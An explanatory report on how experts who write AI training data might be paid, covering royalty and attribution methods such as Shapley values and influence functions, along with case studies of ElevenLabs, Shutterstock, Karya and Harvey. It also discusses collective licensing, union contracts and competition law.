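A royalty depends on what a particular product earns, while the value of company shares depends on how the whole company does. A tax lawyer could therefore earn money from an AI tax adviser even if the rest of the developer's business did badly. But someone has to work out what the product earned and how much each contributor should get.

### What the contract has to settle

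In each period, a contributor receives

revenue base × rate × contributor's share of the pool.

The revenue base is the money used to calculate the royalty. The rate is the fraction of it that goes to contributors as a group, and the allocation rule divides that pool among them. The contract also has to specify how long payments last and who may audit the payer's figures.

Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from an AI tax adviser and pays 5% of that to the experts who wrote the 5,000 tasks used to train it. If each task counts equally, an expert earns $100 per task in the first year. If the payment then falls by 15% a year as the rubrics go out of date, each task brings in about $667 in total. Mercor's intellectual-property lawyers get about $2,000 per task without waiting. The tax adviser would have to earn $30 million a year for the royalty to match that, so most experts would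 probably want a royalty on top of their fee rather than instead of it.

The revenue base is easy to define for a tax product but not for a general chatbot, whose subscribers pay one price to ask about tax and anything else. The parties could estimate what fraction of use concerns tax. They could also base the royalty on what the developer paid for the data, which is easier to establish but usually much less than the product earns. Profit is a riskier base for experts than revenue because a fast-growing company may report losses for years.

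A royalty on a single model ends when the developer retires that model. A contract that also covers successors has to define them carefully, because a developer can train a new model on the old one's answers without reusing the original rubrics. Auditing is also difficult, even for contractors who know who the client is, because no developer would let thousands of them inspect its accounts separately. A collective agreement could appoint one auditor for everyone.

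### Dividing the pool

Paying everyone an equal share is the cheapest rule to administer, but it gives nobody a reason to take extra care. Paying by volume rewards people who contribute more material, including those who pad it. Paying by use rewards contributions that customers choose, but it works only if customers can choose them separately. Paying by attribution, which means estimating how much a contribution improved a model or shaped an output, comes closest to paying people for what their work achieved.

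Suppose experts A and B know the same thing, worth 60 to the developer, and C knows something else, worth 40. Their combined knowledge is worth 100. A split by headcount gives each of them 33.3. If A wrote 200 pages and B and C wrote 100 each, a split by volume gives A 50 and B and C 25 each, even though A taught the system nothing that B didn't.

A contributor's leave-one-out value is how much the total would fall without them. A's is zero because the developer would still have B's identical knowledge, and B's is zero for the same reason. C's is 40. The rule therefore pays out only 40 of the 100, and A and B get nothing even though they supplied the most valuable knowledge. Bargaining alone has the same weakness.

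A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add across every order in which the contributors could join.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

A and B share the credit for what they both know, and the payments add up to the full 100. This seems fairer, but it is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't measure what the developer would lose by dropping A.

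The Shapley value is also open to cheating. If A submits the same knowledge under two names, three contributors share the 60 and each gets 20. A collects 40 and B's payment falls from 30 to 20. A data firm that used it would have to check identities and look for disguised copies.

### The cost of finding out who helped

An exact leave-one-out calculation requires retraining the system without each contributor in turn. With 30,000 contributors and training runs that cost $1 million each, that would cost $30 billion. The Shapley value requires even more computation because it uses the value of every possible combination of contributors. Three people have eight combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. Developers can sample some of the combinations, but that still takes many training runs. They can also treat all the tax lawyers as one contributor and split their payment by another rule,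 but that avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is measuring what each lawyer contributed.

Influence functions avoid retraining. They estimate how a model's error on a test question would change if one training example had counted slightly more. For a training example z and a test question t, the estimate is

−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the model's error and ∇L shows how that error responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. H describes how the error curves as those parameters change together. A negative result means that giving z more weight would reduce the error on t. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

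The approximations may not be good enough to decide anyone's pay. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li et al., 2025) tested them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings, partly because of approximation errors and partly because a change in a model's parameters does not reliably predict a change in its behaviour.

Other methods look more promising. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates contributions at each step of training and adds them up, with almost no extra computing time in its fastest version. But the experiments used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, and the scores apply to only one training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicted the effect of removing training data almost perfectly for the fairly small models tested. But the method has to work back through the training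 run for each output it explains, which would take far too much computation for a product that answers millions of questions a day.

A developer could instead calculate scores once a year on a fixed set of test questions. Someone would have to choose the questions, and that choice would determine who gets paid. A specialist in a rare disease would earn nothing if no question mentioned the disease. Even perfect influence functions would do little for A and B, because they approximate leave-one-out value.

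### A cloned voice and a legal rubric

ElevenLabs, which makes AI speech software, runs the largest royalty scheme with published totals. People upload a clone of their voice, and they are paid when customers use it, with the software counting the characters spoken. Because customers pick the voice, nobody has to work out whose work contributed to the output. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library* offers creators a standard royalty or a rate they set themselves, and updates their usage figures daily.

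Customers don't pick which expert's rubric shapes a model's answer, and the rubric's contribution is hard to trace. Suppose a property lawyer writes a rubric that marks answers down for overlooking a tenant's right to end a lease early, and a model trained on it later points out such a right to a customer. The answer contains none of the lawyer's words, and the model may have learned the point from that rubric, a textbook, another lawyer's rubric or all three. A correction is even harder to trace, because when it works, the model doesn't make the mistake. And if the developer used the rubric only to decide which of two models to release, it didn't affect the training.

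According to ElevenLabs' *Payouts*, voice owners earn money only when paying customers use their voices. The standard rate depends on how much notice the owner will give before withdrawing the voice, from none to two years. ElevenLabs pays about once a week, usually once the owner has earned $10.

ElevenLabs (2026) reports that creators had earned more than $22 million by the middle of 2026, double the total six months earlier. It counted more than 10,400 creators who were earning money. Those figures imply an average of about $2,100 each since the scheme began, and about $175 a month over the latest six months. The company doesn't give a median, but its success stories suggest that earnings are very unequal. Simon Patrick, an audiobook producer, makes a full-time living from his voice. The actor Jessica Anne Bogart has earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of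 acting.

An older ElevenLabs guide listed a standard rate of about $0.03 per 1,000 characters. A 70,000-word novel has about 420,000 characters, so the voice's owner would earn roughly $12.60 when the voice narrates one. ElevenLabs says authors can now produce an audiobook for under $100 in credits, while Patrick had faced a price of more than $3,000 per title. The owner gets a respectable share of the new price, more than 12%, but that price is much lower. The owner would need about 14 such novels a month to earn the average of $175.

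The company also sets the rules. ElevenLabs' *What are Voice Actor Payouts?*, an earlier version of the terms, required people to keep a paid subscription to receive their earnings. The current rules dropped that requirement, which helped creators, but later changes might not help them.

### Shutterstock pays by volume

Shutterstock, which licenses photographs and other images, shares revenue with contributors when an AI developer buys a dataset containing their work. Shutterstock says that contributors as a group receive an average of 20% of the revenue, and that each person's share depends on how much of their material the dataset contains. The money goes into a pool called the Contributor Fund, along with royalties from Shutterstock's own AI image generator. For 3D models, TurboSquid's *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?* says payments come every three to six months.

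Contributors' shares in these deals are based on the price of the dataset, so a photographer earns nothing extra if the buyer's image generator becomes a huge success. Contributors also can't check the calculation, because Shutterstock's record of which images went into which dataset is internal and their accounts show only a payment from the fund.

The best independent evidence on payments comes from Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer who asked 58 others what they had received in May 2023. The median was $0.0069 per image, and the median portfolio had 2,112 images, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). A photographer at both medians would have received about $15. Kneschke multiplied the median rate by Shutterstock's 615 million images to estimate a total of $4.24 million, a rough extrapolation from a small group of photographers who chose to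 answer. Shutterstock did not confirm the figure when PetaPixel asked. Kneschke considered the payments unfairly low.

Shutterstock said that only about 1% of contributors had opted out of data deals. The low rate may not reflect support, because Shutterstock included people's work by default. It began selling datasets in 2021 but didn't introduce the opt-out until January 2023, and opting out affects only future datasets. Many contributors may never have seen the setting, and someone who dislikes AI training may still prefer $15 to nothing. Unsplash's unpaid photographers reacted more strongly, but the two sites differ in too many ways to conclude that the royalty caused the difference.

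Other image companies have promised less, or taken longer to pay. In September 2026, Adobe paid contributors a bonus for work it had considered for training its Firefly image models. The bonus depends partly on how many licences customers bought for the work, which could be a crude measure of quality. Adobe pays it at its own discretion, so contributors can't claim it as a debt, as they could with a royalty. Getty Images pledged in September 2023 to compensate people whose work it used for training. More than a year later, a contributor who writes the blog Brutally Honest Microstock was still waiting to hear when Getty would pay or how much (*Where's the Pay*, 2024).

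A contract can also leave contributors with little protection if a company cuts the rate. In *Contributor responses to the interim report* (2026), evidence to a UK inquiry into Shutterstock's planned merger with Getty, one contributor said a royalty cut in 2020 had immediately reduced their earnings per download. They had no other site of similar reach to move to. They also objected to a term in Shutterstock's contract that restricts contributors' legal claims. The cut applied to ordinary image sales, but an expert with an AI royalty would face the same risk if the payer could change the rate without their agreement.

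### Karya pays when it sells the data again

Karya, a non-profit in India, pays low-income people to record speech and do other data work in their own languages. In 2023 it paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, according to TIME. When Karya resells a dataset, it gives all the revenue to the people who made it, in proportion to the hours they worked.

Karya's co-founder Manu Chopra explained how it splits revenue with workers in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025). If Google pays $100 for a dataset, workers receive about $75 and Karya keeps $25 for its costs. If Microsoft then buys the same data for $100, workers receive all of it, because the first sale covered Karya's costs.

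When TIME visited in 2023, Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 people, or $29 each. It had paid nearly $800,000 in wages to some 30,000 people, so royalties added about 15% to the wage bill and reached fewer than one worker in seven. TIME's reporter met none of the royalty recipients. The villagers he interviewed had just started, and Chopra said Karya had only recently gathered enough data to attract buyers for resale.

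Karya has since grown. Its *End of The Year 2025* reports 134,565 workers and more than $3.2 million in wages. But one of its biggest projects, which involved more than 48,000 people, is producing data that will be free for anyone to use. This may be the best outcome for speakers of neglected languages, but it means nobody is likely to pay for another copy of the data.

Karya says publicly that workers earn royalties whenever their data is used. But the system Chopra describes pays them only when another customer buys the data, so they receive nothing more if the first buyer trains ten models on it. This makes the scheme easy to run, because Karya needs only a list of sales and a record of hours, and doesn't have to trace anything inside a model.

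Experts would find this arrangement harder to copy. Chopra says that a buyer may pay ten times as much for exclusive data, and he expects demand for exclusivity to grow as datasets become more specialised. At that price, workers would get $750 from an exclusive sale if they kept their usual 75%. A non-exclusive sale pays them $75 plus $100 for each resale, so they would need seven resales to earn more. A developer that pays $300 an hour for corporate lawyers probably doesn't want its competitors to have the same rubrics. Policy Circle's opinion article *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* adds that commercial firms prefer to buy data outright because tracking continuing claims is a burden.

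Karya's data seems to be good. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher and unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, told TIME that its error rate was typically below 1%, and she credited the relatively high wages. Workers also got a 50% bonus once Karya had validated their recordings, so either the wages or the bonus could explain the low error rate. The workers TIME met had never received a royalty.

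### A law firm's share of Harvey's revenue

In April 2025 A&O Shearman, an international law firm, and Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, announced that they would build AI agents for complex legal work such as antitrust filings and loan reviews. They planned to sell the agents to other firms and companies and share the revenue. They did not disclose each side's percentage in the announcement.

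This is the closest of the four schemes to the work of Mercor's lawyers. Its revenue base is clear because Harvey can count what customers pay for a particular agent. The other party is a single firm, so there is no pool to divide among strangers, and the firm has its own lawyers to negotiate the contract and check the accounts.

The money goes to the firm, however, and a partnership's profits normally go to its partners. A junior lawyer who spends a month correcting the loan-review agent therefore gets a share only if the firm decides to pay one. The arrangement shows that an organisation with scarce expertise and a well-known name can get a revenue share from an AI company, but it is much weaker evidence that the people who do the training can get one.

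### When a royalty makes it easier to replace people

All these schemes are based on the assumption that a royalty compensates people for sales they may lose to AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how a royalty could also increase those losses. It models a platform like Shutterstock that sells both human creators' images and images from an AI system trained on their work. The platform sets both prices.

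The model includes two creators, one of whom makes better images. Each gets a share of the revenue from their own sales and leaves if their income doesn't cover the cost of staying. A creator who leaves takes their training data with them, which makes the AI worse.

If the platform pays creators nothing for training, it has to keep human images cheap so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay. If it shares AI revenue with creators, the weaker one will stay even without any sales, so the platform can raise the price of human images and move customers to the AI.

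The table shows one of the paper's numerical examples, scaled to 100 customers and with the model's prices multiplied by $100. Creators get 30% of the revenue from their own images. In the right-hand column, they also split 30% of the AI revenue equally.

| | No payment for training | Creators share AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human image | $35 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | $55 | $55 |
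| Customers of the weaker creator | 5 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 35 | 7.5 |
| Customers of the AI | 60 | 92.5 |
| Weaker creator's income | $52 | $763 |
| Stronger creator's income | $367 | $904 |
| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |

In the right-hand column, the AI takes more than nine-tenths of the market, although it is no better or cheaper. Both creators earn far more than before. Customers lose, because human images cost more and the AI's price equals the full value of its images to them. The platform also earns less, so in this example it would pay creators only if the law or a contract required it to. Where creators' costs are higher, it may choose to pay them, because keeping them through sales becomes more expensive.

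If the platform pays the creators for training, it keeps raising the price of human images as AI improves, until nobody buys them and both creators earn only royalties. Otherwise, it leaves that price unchanged and the creators keep their customers.

### How far the result applies to experts

The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, which contributors to Claru AI can't do. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights has less reason to protect creators' sales, even without a royalty. Claru's contributors may therefore have no such protection for a royalty to remove.

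The protection also comes from having only two creators, both essential to the AI. Shutterstock would hardly be affected if one photographer removed 2,112 images from a collection of 615 million, so it has no reason to keep prices low for that photographer. It would have to worry only if many photographers were likely to leave together. The same is true of a developer with several thousand interchangeable lawyers.

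In most professions, no single company sets the price of both the expert's work and the AI. A developer that trains a medical AI doesn't decide what a doctor charges for an appointment, so it can't raise that price to push patients towards the AI. The model fits a law firm or consultancy better, if it sells its staff's time alongside an AI system trained on their work. A firm in A&O Shearman's position could raise its hourly rates for routine loan reviews to steer clients to its AI agent, while a revenue share kept its experts willing to update the agent.

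The large rise in creators' incomes comes partly from the 30% rate, which is an assumption of the model. In the example, the weaker creator needs only $52 to stay. If prices remained the same, just over 2% of AI revenue would cover that. The creator would then earn no more than they did without any payment for training, and would have no customers left. So the prediction that royalties make creators better off holds only if something such as a law or a strong bargaining position keeps the rate well above the minimum.

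How the AI revenue is divided affects which creators stay on the platform. If the creators in the example divided it according to how much each one's work improved the AI, about $208 would move from the weaker creator to the stronger, leaving the weaker with $555 and the stronger with $1,112. Both would still stay. But if the weaker creator's images improved the AI very little, their payment under this rule might not cover their costs, whereas an equal split could still keep them on the platform.

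The model is a useful warning about what a platform might do with its prices, but no one has tested it on a real platform. It also leaves out creators' decisions about how carefully to work and whether to make anything new, so it can't show whether a royalty would produce better training data.

### What experts might do for a royalty

The existing schemes show that people will join when the payment is clear and joining takes little effort. More than 10,400 people earn money from their voices on ElevenLabs. But they sell a recording of about two hours that can keep earning money, while a rubric may take 20 hours to write and lose value each year. None of the schemes compared people offered a royalty with similar people offered the same amount in cash, so nobody knows whether royalties attract experts who would refuse a fee. A surgeon with a high income might accept the delay and risk of a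 royalty more easily than a writer who needs money for next month's rent.

A royalty could encourage more effort than shares do, but only with a good allocation rule. In the earlier example, the tax adviser's contributors receive 5% of its revenue. Suppose one lawyer takes extra care over a rubric, and this adds $10,000 a year to the product's sales. The pool grows by $500 a year. If the developer can attribute the gain correctly, the lawyer gets all $500. If it splits the pool equally among 5,000 tasks, the lawyer gets an extra ten cents per task. Dividing the pool by volume is no better, and would encourage the lawyer to write a second rubric quickly instead of improving the first.

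Accurate attribution would also reward know-how that reviewers miss. In the example of A, B and C, an expert who repeats what someone else has already taught the system earns 30 under the Shapley value, while one who found something new worth 60 would earn all 60. But experts would have a reason to find out what was in the developer's test and write for it. With the methods available now, a contributor could lose a year's royalty because of an error in the scores and have no practical way to prove the error.

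For now, royalties are most practical where an expert's contribution stays separate enough for customers to choose it. A small named team that built an agent for loan reviews could earn a royalty each time a client used it, much as ElevenLabs pays the owner of a voice. The team would see its usage figures and gain directly from fixing the agent's mistakes. Regular usage statements would also provide some of the credit that workers in the study by Song and colleagues wanted. A lawyer whose rubric is one of thousands used to train a general model has no such figures, and would have to trust the developer's formula or find someone with enough power to negotiate a better one.

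## Licences negotiated by professional bodies

A union, guild or society can hire an auditor that none of its members could afford alone, and it can negotiate a collective licence for thousands of them. Music societies have long sold radio stations collective licences to play their members' songs. But songwriters already have rights in their songs, and it is much less clear what a society of cardiologists or tax lawyers could sell.

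### What a body can license

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, such as the wording of a report, and performers have rights in their recorded performances. Neither protects methods or know-how. If a cardiologist writes a rubric that deducts points for recommending a drug without checking the patient's kidneys, copyright may cover the wording, but anyone can teach a model the same rule in other words.

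Many experts don't own the rights to what they write. Employers usually own what their staff write at work, and data firms' contracts transfer contractors' rights to the firms. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a start-up had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a competing research tool. Lawyers employed as editors had written the summaries, but the claim belonged to their employer, Thomson Reuters.

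Clients and patients may have claims as well. A law firm can't license a client's confidential contract just because its lawyers drafted it, and a doctor's notes are also a record of someone's illness. A professional body can't give permission on behalf of those clients and patients.

Even when members do own their work, a developer may not need a licence to train on it. Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, summarises how courts have ruled so far:

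| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | Training is fair use, so it needs no permission |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US) | Training is not fair use |
| ANI Media v. OpenAI (India) | Training is fair dealing, a similar exception |
| Like Company v. Google (EU) | Training is allowed, but outputs may infringe |
| Kneschke v. LAION (Germany) | Non-profit research bodies may collect works for training datasets |
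| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | The model is not an infringing copy, because it does not store the works |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | Storing song lyrics in the model and reproducing them infringes |

These rulings matter most for work that already exists. Whatever the courts decide about copying, a developer who wants a new rubric needs an expert to write it. A body that represents rubric-writers therefore gets its power from its members' willingness to turn down work until the terms improve. That makes it more like a union than a music society, and competition law treats the two differently.

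### A legal right to one's expertise

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (The Hamilton Project, 2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that intellectual property law offers little protection against the "industrial-scale harvesting of human expertise". They write that few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them, yet experts do this when their company trains AI on their work. To give workers more to bargain with, they propose legal frameworks that support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output. They expect this to give workers more control and preserve their reasons to learn new skills.

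Such a right could give a union of hospital radiologists something to license. But the economists give it only three paragraphs, as one of nine policies, and don't specify its design. A radiologist may have learned a way of reading scans from a supervisor and practised it on the hospital's equipment, and 10,000 colleagues may know it too. If each of them could sell it separately, competition would push the price close to zero, but if one could stop the others from selling it, that person would in effect hold a patent on an ordinary professional skill.

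Joshua Gans, who co-wrote the model of completion bonuses, has criticised the wider plan. According to AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* (2026), he sees a contradiction in calling a technology "pro-worker" if it makes expertise more valuable, since expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans shares the aim of spreading income and wealth more equally but says the paper left him unsure what "pro-worker" means.

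The economists' example of taxi drivers shows that stronger rights could hurt people trying to enter an occupation. Ride-hailing apps made it unnecessary for drivers to know a city's streets. Employment of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. A right to charge for street knowledge might have protected existing drivers, but it could have kept out many of the new ones. The same paper recommends loosening the licensing rules that keep people out of professions, and a new right for existing members could work against that.

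### From mandate to payment

Collecting societies, which license many owners' works and distribute the money, have the most experience of running collective licences. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has developed one for AI, which it says covers training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and retrieval (looking up documents while answering).

A society first needs a mandate, meaning authority from the owners. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains that publishers opt in to the UK scheme through Publishers' Licensing Services, which developed it with the CLA and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). The partners first planned to launch in the third quarter of 2025. They had begun inviting publishers by March 2026, according to Copyright Agency (2026), a similar Australian body that was consulting its own members about AI.

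Opting in shows clear consent but may leave the society with too little work to license. A society can instead include all its members unless they opt out. Nordic countries go further with extended collective licences. These let a society that represents enough owners in a field license the work of non-members too, though non-members can usually withdraw. Developers get a fuller catalogue, but it includes work by people who may never have heard of the scheme.

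ALCS surveyed 13,574 of its author members, and about 81% said they would welcome a collective licence, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. Members were generally open to AI training if they gave permission (91%), received fair compensation (96%) and got credit (87%). The press release *Only 7% of authors have given permission for AI to be trained* adds that 72% would expect to be able to opt out. The licence didn't exist yet and had no price, so the answers don't show how many members would sign one.

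The licence must also state which uses and future models it covers, and whether members can still sell directly. The UK licence is meant to complement direct deals. The CLA's general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a UK Parliament committee that such deals tend to involve larger developers and larger publishers, leaving many other rightsholders without access to the market. A collective licence could help smaller rightsholders. But if owners of the most wanted material keep selling it separately, the society can license only the rest, which will fetch a lower price.

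Music societies have been more open about what they charge. In 2024 GEMA, which represents songwriters, composers and music publishers in Germany, announced an asking price of 30% of net revenue for AI music services. STIM, its Swedish counterpart, launched a licence in September 2025 that combines fees with a share of revenue, and signed up the Swedish start-up Songfox as the first customer.

GEMA's rate would bring in $3 million a year from the AI tax adviser with annual revenue of $10 million. If the society kept 10% for its costs and split the rest equally among 5,000 tasks, it would pay $540 per task in the first year. That is more than five times the payment in the earlier royalty example, entirely because the rate is higher. A society of tax lawyers would need enough power to get the developer to accept that rate.

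A society has to know whose work the developer used before it can distribute the money. STIM requires its licensees to use software from the company Sureel to trace which songs influenced an output. A society for rubric-writers would first need to know who wrote what, but only the data firm has a full record, and non-disclosure agreements may prevent contributors from telling their own society.

Finally, someone has to pursue developers that don't pay. In July 2026, a Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an AI music company, over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno must disclose the relevant profits, but that the judgment isn't final and the court hasn't yet decided damages. GEMA's earlier win against OpenAI is also under appeal.

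The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges found Suno had infringed copyright even by training in the United States, and that they spent 30 pages on American fair use. Few songwriters could have paid for such a case alone. It also helped GEMA that anyone can hear the evidence. A model trained on a tax lawyer's rubric produces nothing as recognisable, so a society of tax lawyers would depend on developers to disclose what they had used.

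A House of Lords committee has recommended detailed disclosure rules for the UK, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). In its August 2026 response to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, the government agreed that more openness could help rightsholders but committed only to looking at best practice.

### What unions have won

SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, has detailed terms for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. It has separate terms for synthetic performers, which look like real people but aren't copies of anyone identifiable. The table shows some current terms for both, and what unions have won on the sale of existing work for AI training.

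| Use | What the employer owes |
|---|---|
| Replica in a commercial | The same fees as if the performer had appeared in person |
| Synthetic performer in a commercial with a human in a main on-camera role | 1.5 session fees, plus pension and health contributions |
| Replica made outside the production, used in film or television | At least the day rate, plus payments for reuse where a human would get them |
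| Studio licenses performances for AI training | Written notice and, on request, a discussion |
| Studio licenses scripts for AI training | Written notice and, on request, a discussion |
| *Le Monde* licenses articles to AI companies | 25% of the revenue, for its journalists |

DLA Piper (2025) describes the terms for commercials, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes those for film and television. The film and television agreement also bars studios from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. This protects the union's main source of power, the strike, because studios could otherwise keep filming with replicas of the strikers.

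The unions have won much less on training. The actors' clause applies only when a studio takes payment from an unaffiliated company that is training a commercial AI system for public use. The clause doesn't even require a studio that trains its own model on old performances to tell the union. The Writers Guild of America's summary of its 2026 contract describes a similar duty to notify the guild and discuss "any remuneration for writers". The directors' union also won more openness about such licences, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. None of the three agreements sets a price for training.

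SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for more on synthetic performers in film and television. The "Tilly Tax", an idea nicknamed after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, would have required productions using a synthetic performer to pay into a compensation fund what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this a non-starter. Studios agreed instead to use synthetic performers in human roles only where they bring "significant additional value", and to negotiate with the union first. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means.

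Members approved the contract with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies Four-Year Studio Contract with AI Performer Regulations* reports a turnout of 19.3%, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted for it. Because the contract also covered pay and pensions, the result is weak evidence of what members thought about AI.

The right to refuse consent helps a performer less if they need the job. In a guide to its 2023 contract, SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer could refuse to hire someone who wouldn't agree to a replica. The union also said it could revisit consent for training if courts found that developers need that consent. Its bargaining position on training therefore depends partly on rulings like those in Hollich's list.

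Journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25% of its training revenue, with no ceiling, while other French publishers pay staff fixed sums of several hundred euros a year, according to Briefly's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists*. French law gives press publishers "neighbouring rights", which let them charge platforms for using their articles and entitle journalists to part of the money. In the United States, publishers make secret AI deals and refuse to share details, according to *In France, AI profits go to reporters*, a newsletter from the journalists' union NewsGuild.

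French law doesn't guarantee the 25%. Members of the National Assembly removed a 25% minimum share from a bill on neighbouring rights and left the split to be negotiated at each publisher, according to Particle News' *French lawmakers back bill forcing platforms to share data, pay news publishers*. *Le Monde* often negotiates with platforms alone because its management wants to decide quickly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A Battle over Donations in French Journalism*. The paper is well known enough to do this. Its journalists get their share by bargaining together inside the company.

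A hospital doctors' union could copy *Le Monde*'s terms and ask for 25% of what the hospital earns from selling data. That would have helped the pathologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, at least if the deal also covered equity the hospital received. It would not help Meta's staff, because a company that trains AI for its own use has no licence revenue to divide. Their union would have to negotiate a direct payment for recordings or for lost jobs.

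### A medical society with a registry

Unlike most professional bodies, the American Academy of Ophthalmology has a large collection of its members' data. Since 2014, its IRIS Registry has gathered records from eye doctors' practices across the United States. In the late 2010s the Academy partnered with a company now called Verana Health to process the records and sell access to versions without patients' names, mainly for medical research.

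Doctors take part in return for services such as comparisons with other practices and help with quality reports for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The arrangement shows that busy specialists will contribute data without a cash royalty if their software sends it automatically and they get something useful back. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would spend 20 hours writing a rubric on the same terms.

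The records contain diagnoses, treatments and results, so a developer could use them to predict which patients will lose their sight, but they contain less of the reasoning found in a rubric. Patients also have an interest in the records, but US privacy law generally allows the use of properly de-identified records without asking each patient. A medical society that sells such data has at most its members' authority to do so, and the pathologists' dispute suggests that even members may object if they learn of the deal afterwards.

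### When joint bargaining is illegal

US competition law exempts employees who bargain together through a union. But independent contractors generally count as separate businesses, so if they agree on what to charge, they are usually fixing prices.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to professionals in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city raised their hourly fees. The court ruled this illegal, even though the city was a powerful buyer and the lawyers argued that low fees hurt their clients. Mercor's contract lawyers would risk the same ruling if they together refused to write rubrics for less than $200 an hour.

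A licence for finished work has a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat a music society's blanket licence as automatically illegal. The licence gave broadcasters immediate access to a huge catalogue, which no composer could have offered alone, and composers remained free to sell directly. A guild could try to license a tested library of rubrics in the same way.

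The freedom to sell directly also weakens the guild. In the earlier example of three doctors, the group earned 50 because the developer could get nothing without it. If the developer can buy from each doctor separately, the total may fall back towards 15. The arrangement that is easiest to defend in court may therefore earn members little more than they would get alone.

US law is moving slightly in contractors' favour. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico, although independent contractors, could act together for higher pay because they were selling only their labour. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of gig workers in a policy statement in January 2025. But the statement doesn't bind the courts, and a commission with different members can withdraw it. A royalty on a model's revenue might also look less like pay for labour than an hourly fee.

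The European Commission's 2022 guidelines give contractors more certainty about when they can bargain collectively. The guidelines cover the solo self-employed, who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. These workers may bargain collectively over working conditions if their position is comparable to that of employees. This includes people who earn at least half of their work income from one customer and people who work through digital labour platforms. The Commission also says it won't act against joint bargaining with a customer that has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover.

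A typical contractor on a data platform has another main job, so they would not meet the test of earning half their income from one customer. But the provisions on platforms and large customers could cover many of these contractors, since almost every established AI developer is big enough to count as a large customer. The guidelines are mostly about pay and conditions for the work itself, so they support a minimum fee more firmly than a continuing claim on the model.

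In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) call on competition authorities to create clear exemptions, or "safe harbours", for groups that negotiate over data. They note that US states may also be able to help, because federal competition law sometimes allows arrangements that a state has authorised.

### Statutory licences

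Under a statutory licence, the law itself gives developers permission and requires them to pay. No one has to collect mandates or organise a joint refusal, so the usual problem with competition law does not arise.

In December 2025, a committee set up by the Indian government proposed letting developers train AI on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, with no right for owners to refuse. In return, developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their commercial AI systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a new central body would collect the money and pass it on through organisations for each type of work. Owners who don't belong to one of these organisations could register to receive payments too.

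According to Hollich, an Indian court has since held in the ANI case that training is fair dealing. If that ruling stands, only new legislation could make developers pay, and the AI industry would have a strong reason to oppose it. The European Parliament has so far favoured voluntary deals. In March 2026 it called for help with collective licensing, and statutory licences could now also be on the agenda, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*.

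For experts, the main weakness of India's proposal is that it would cover only copyrighted works. A surgeon's textbook would qualify, but the know-how that a hospital records in the operating theatre might not. The lack of an opt-out would also disappoint the 72% of ALCS members who would expect one. A statutory licence suits people who mainly want to be paid, but those who object to training a replacement would be unable to stop it and would get a payment they never agreed to.

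### Whose interests a strong body would serve

Vincent and colleagues argue more broadly for collective bargaining over information. If cheap copying leaves most of the value with the companies best able to collect and process information, people have less reason to produce anything new. Collective bargaining would keep prices up and give several groups, rather than a few AI companies, power over how AI develops.

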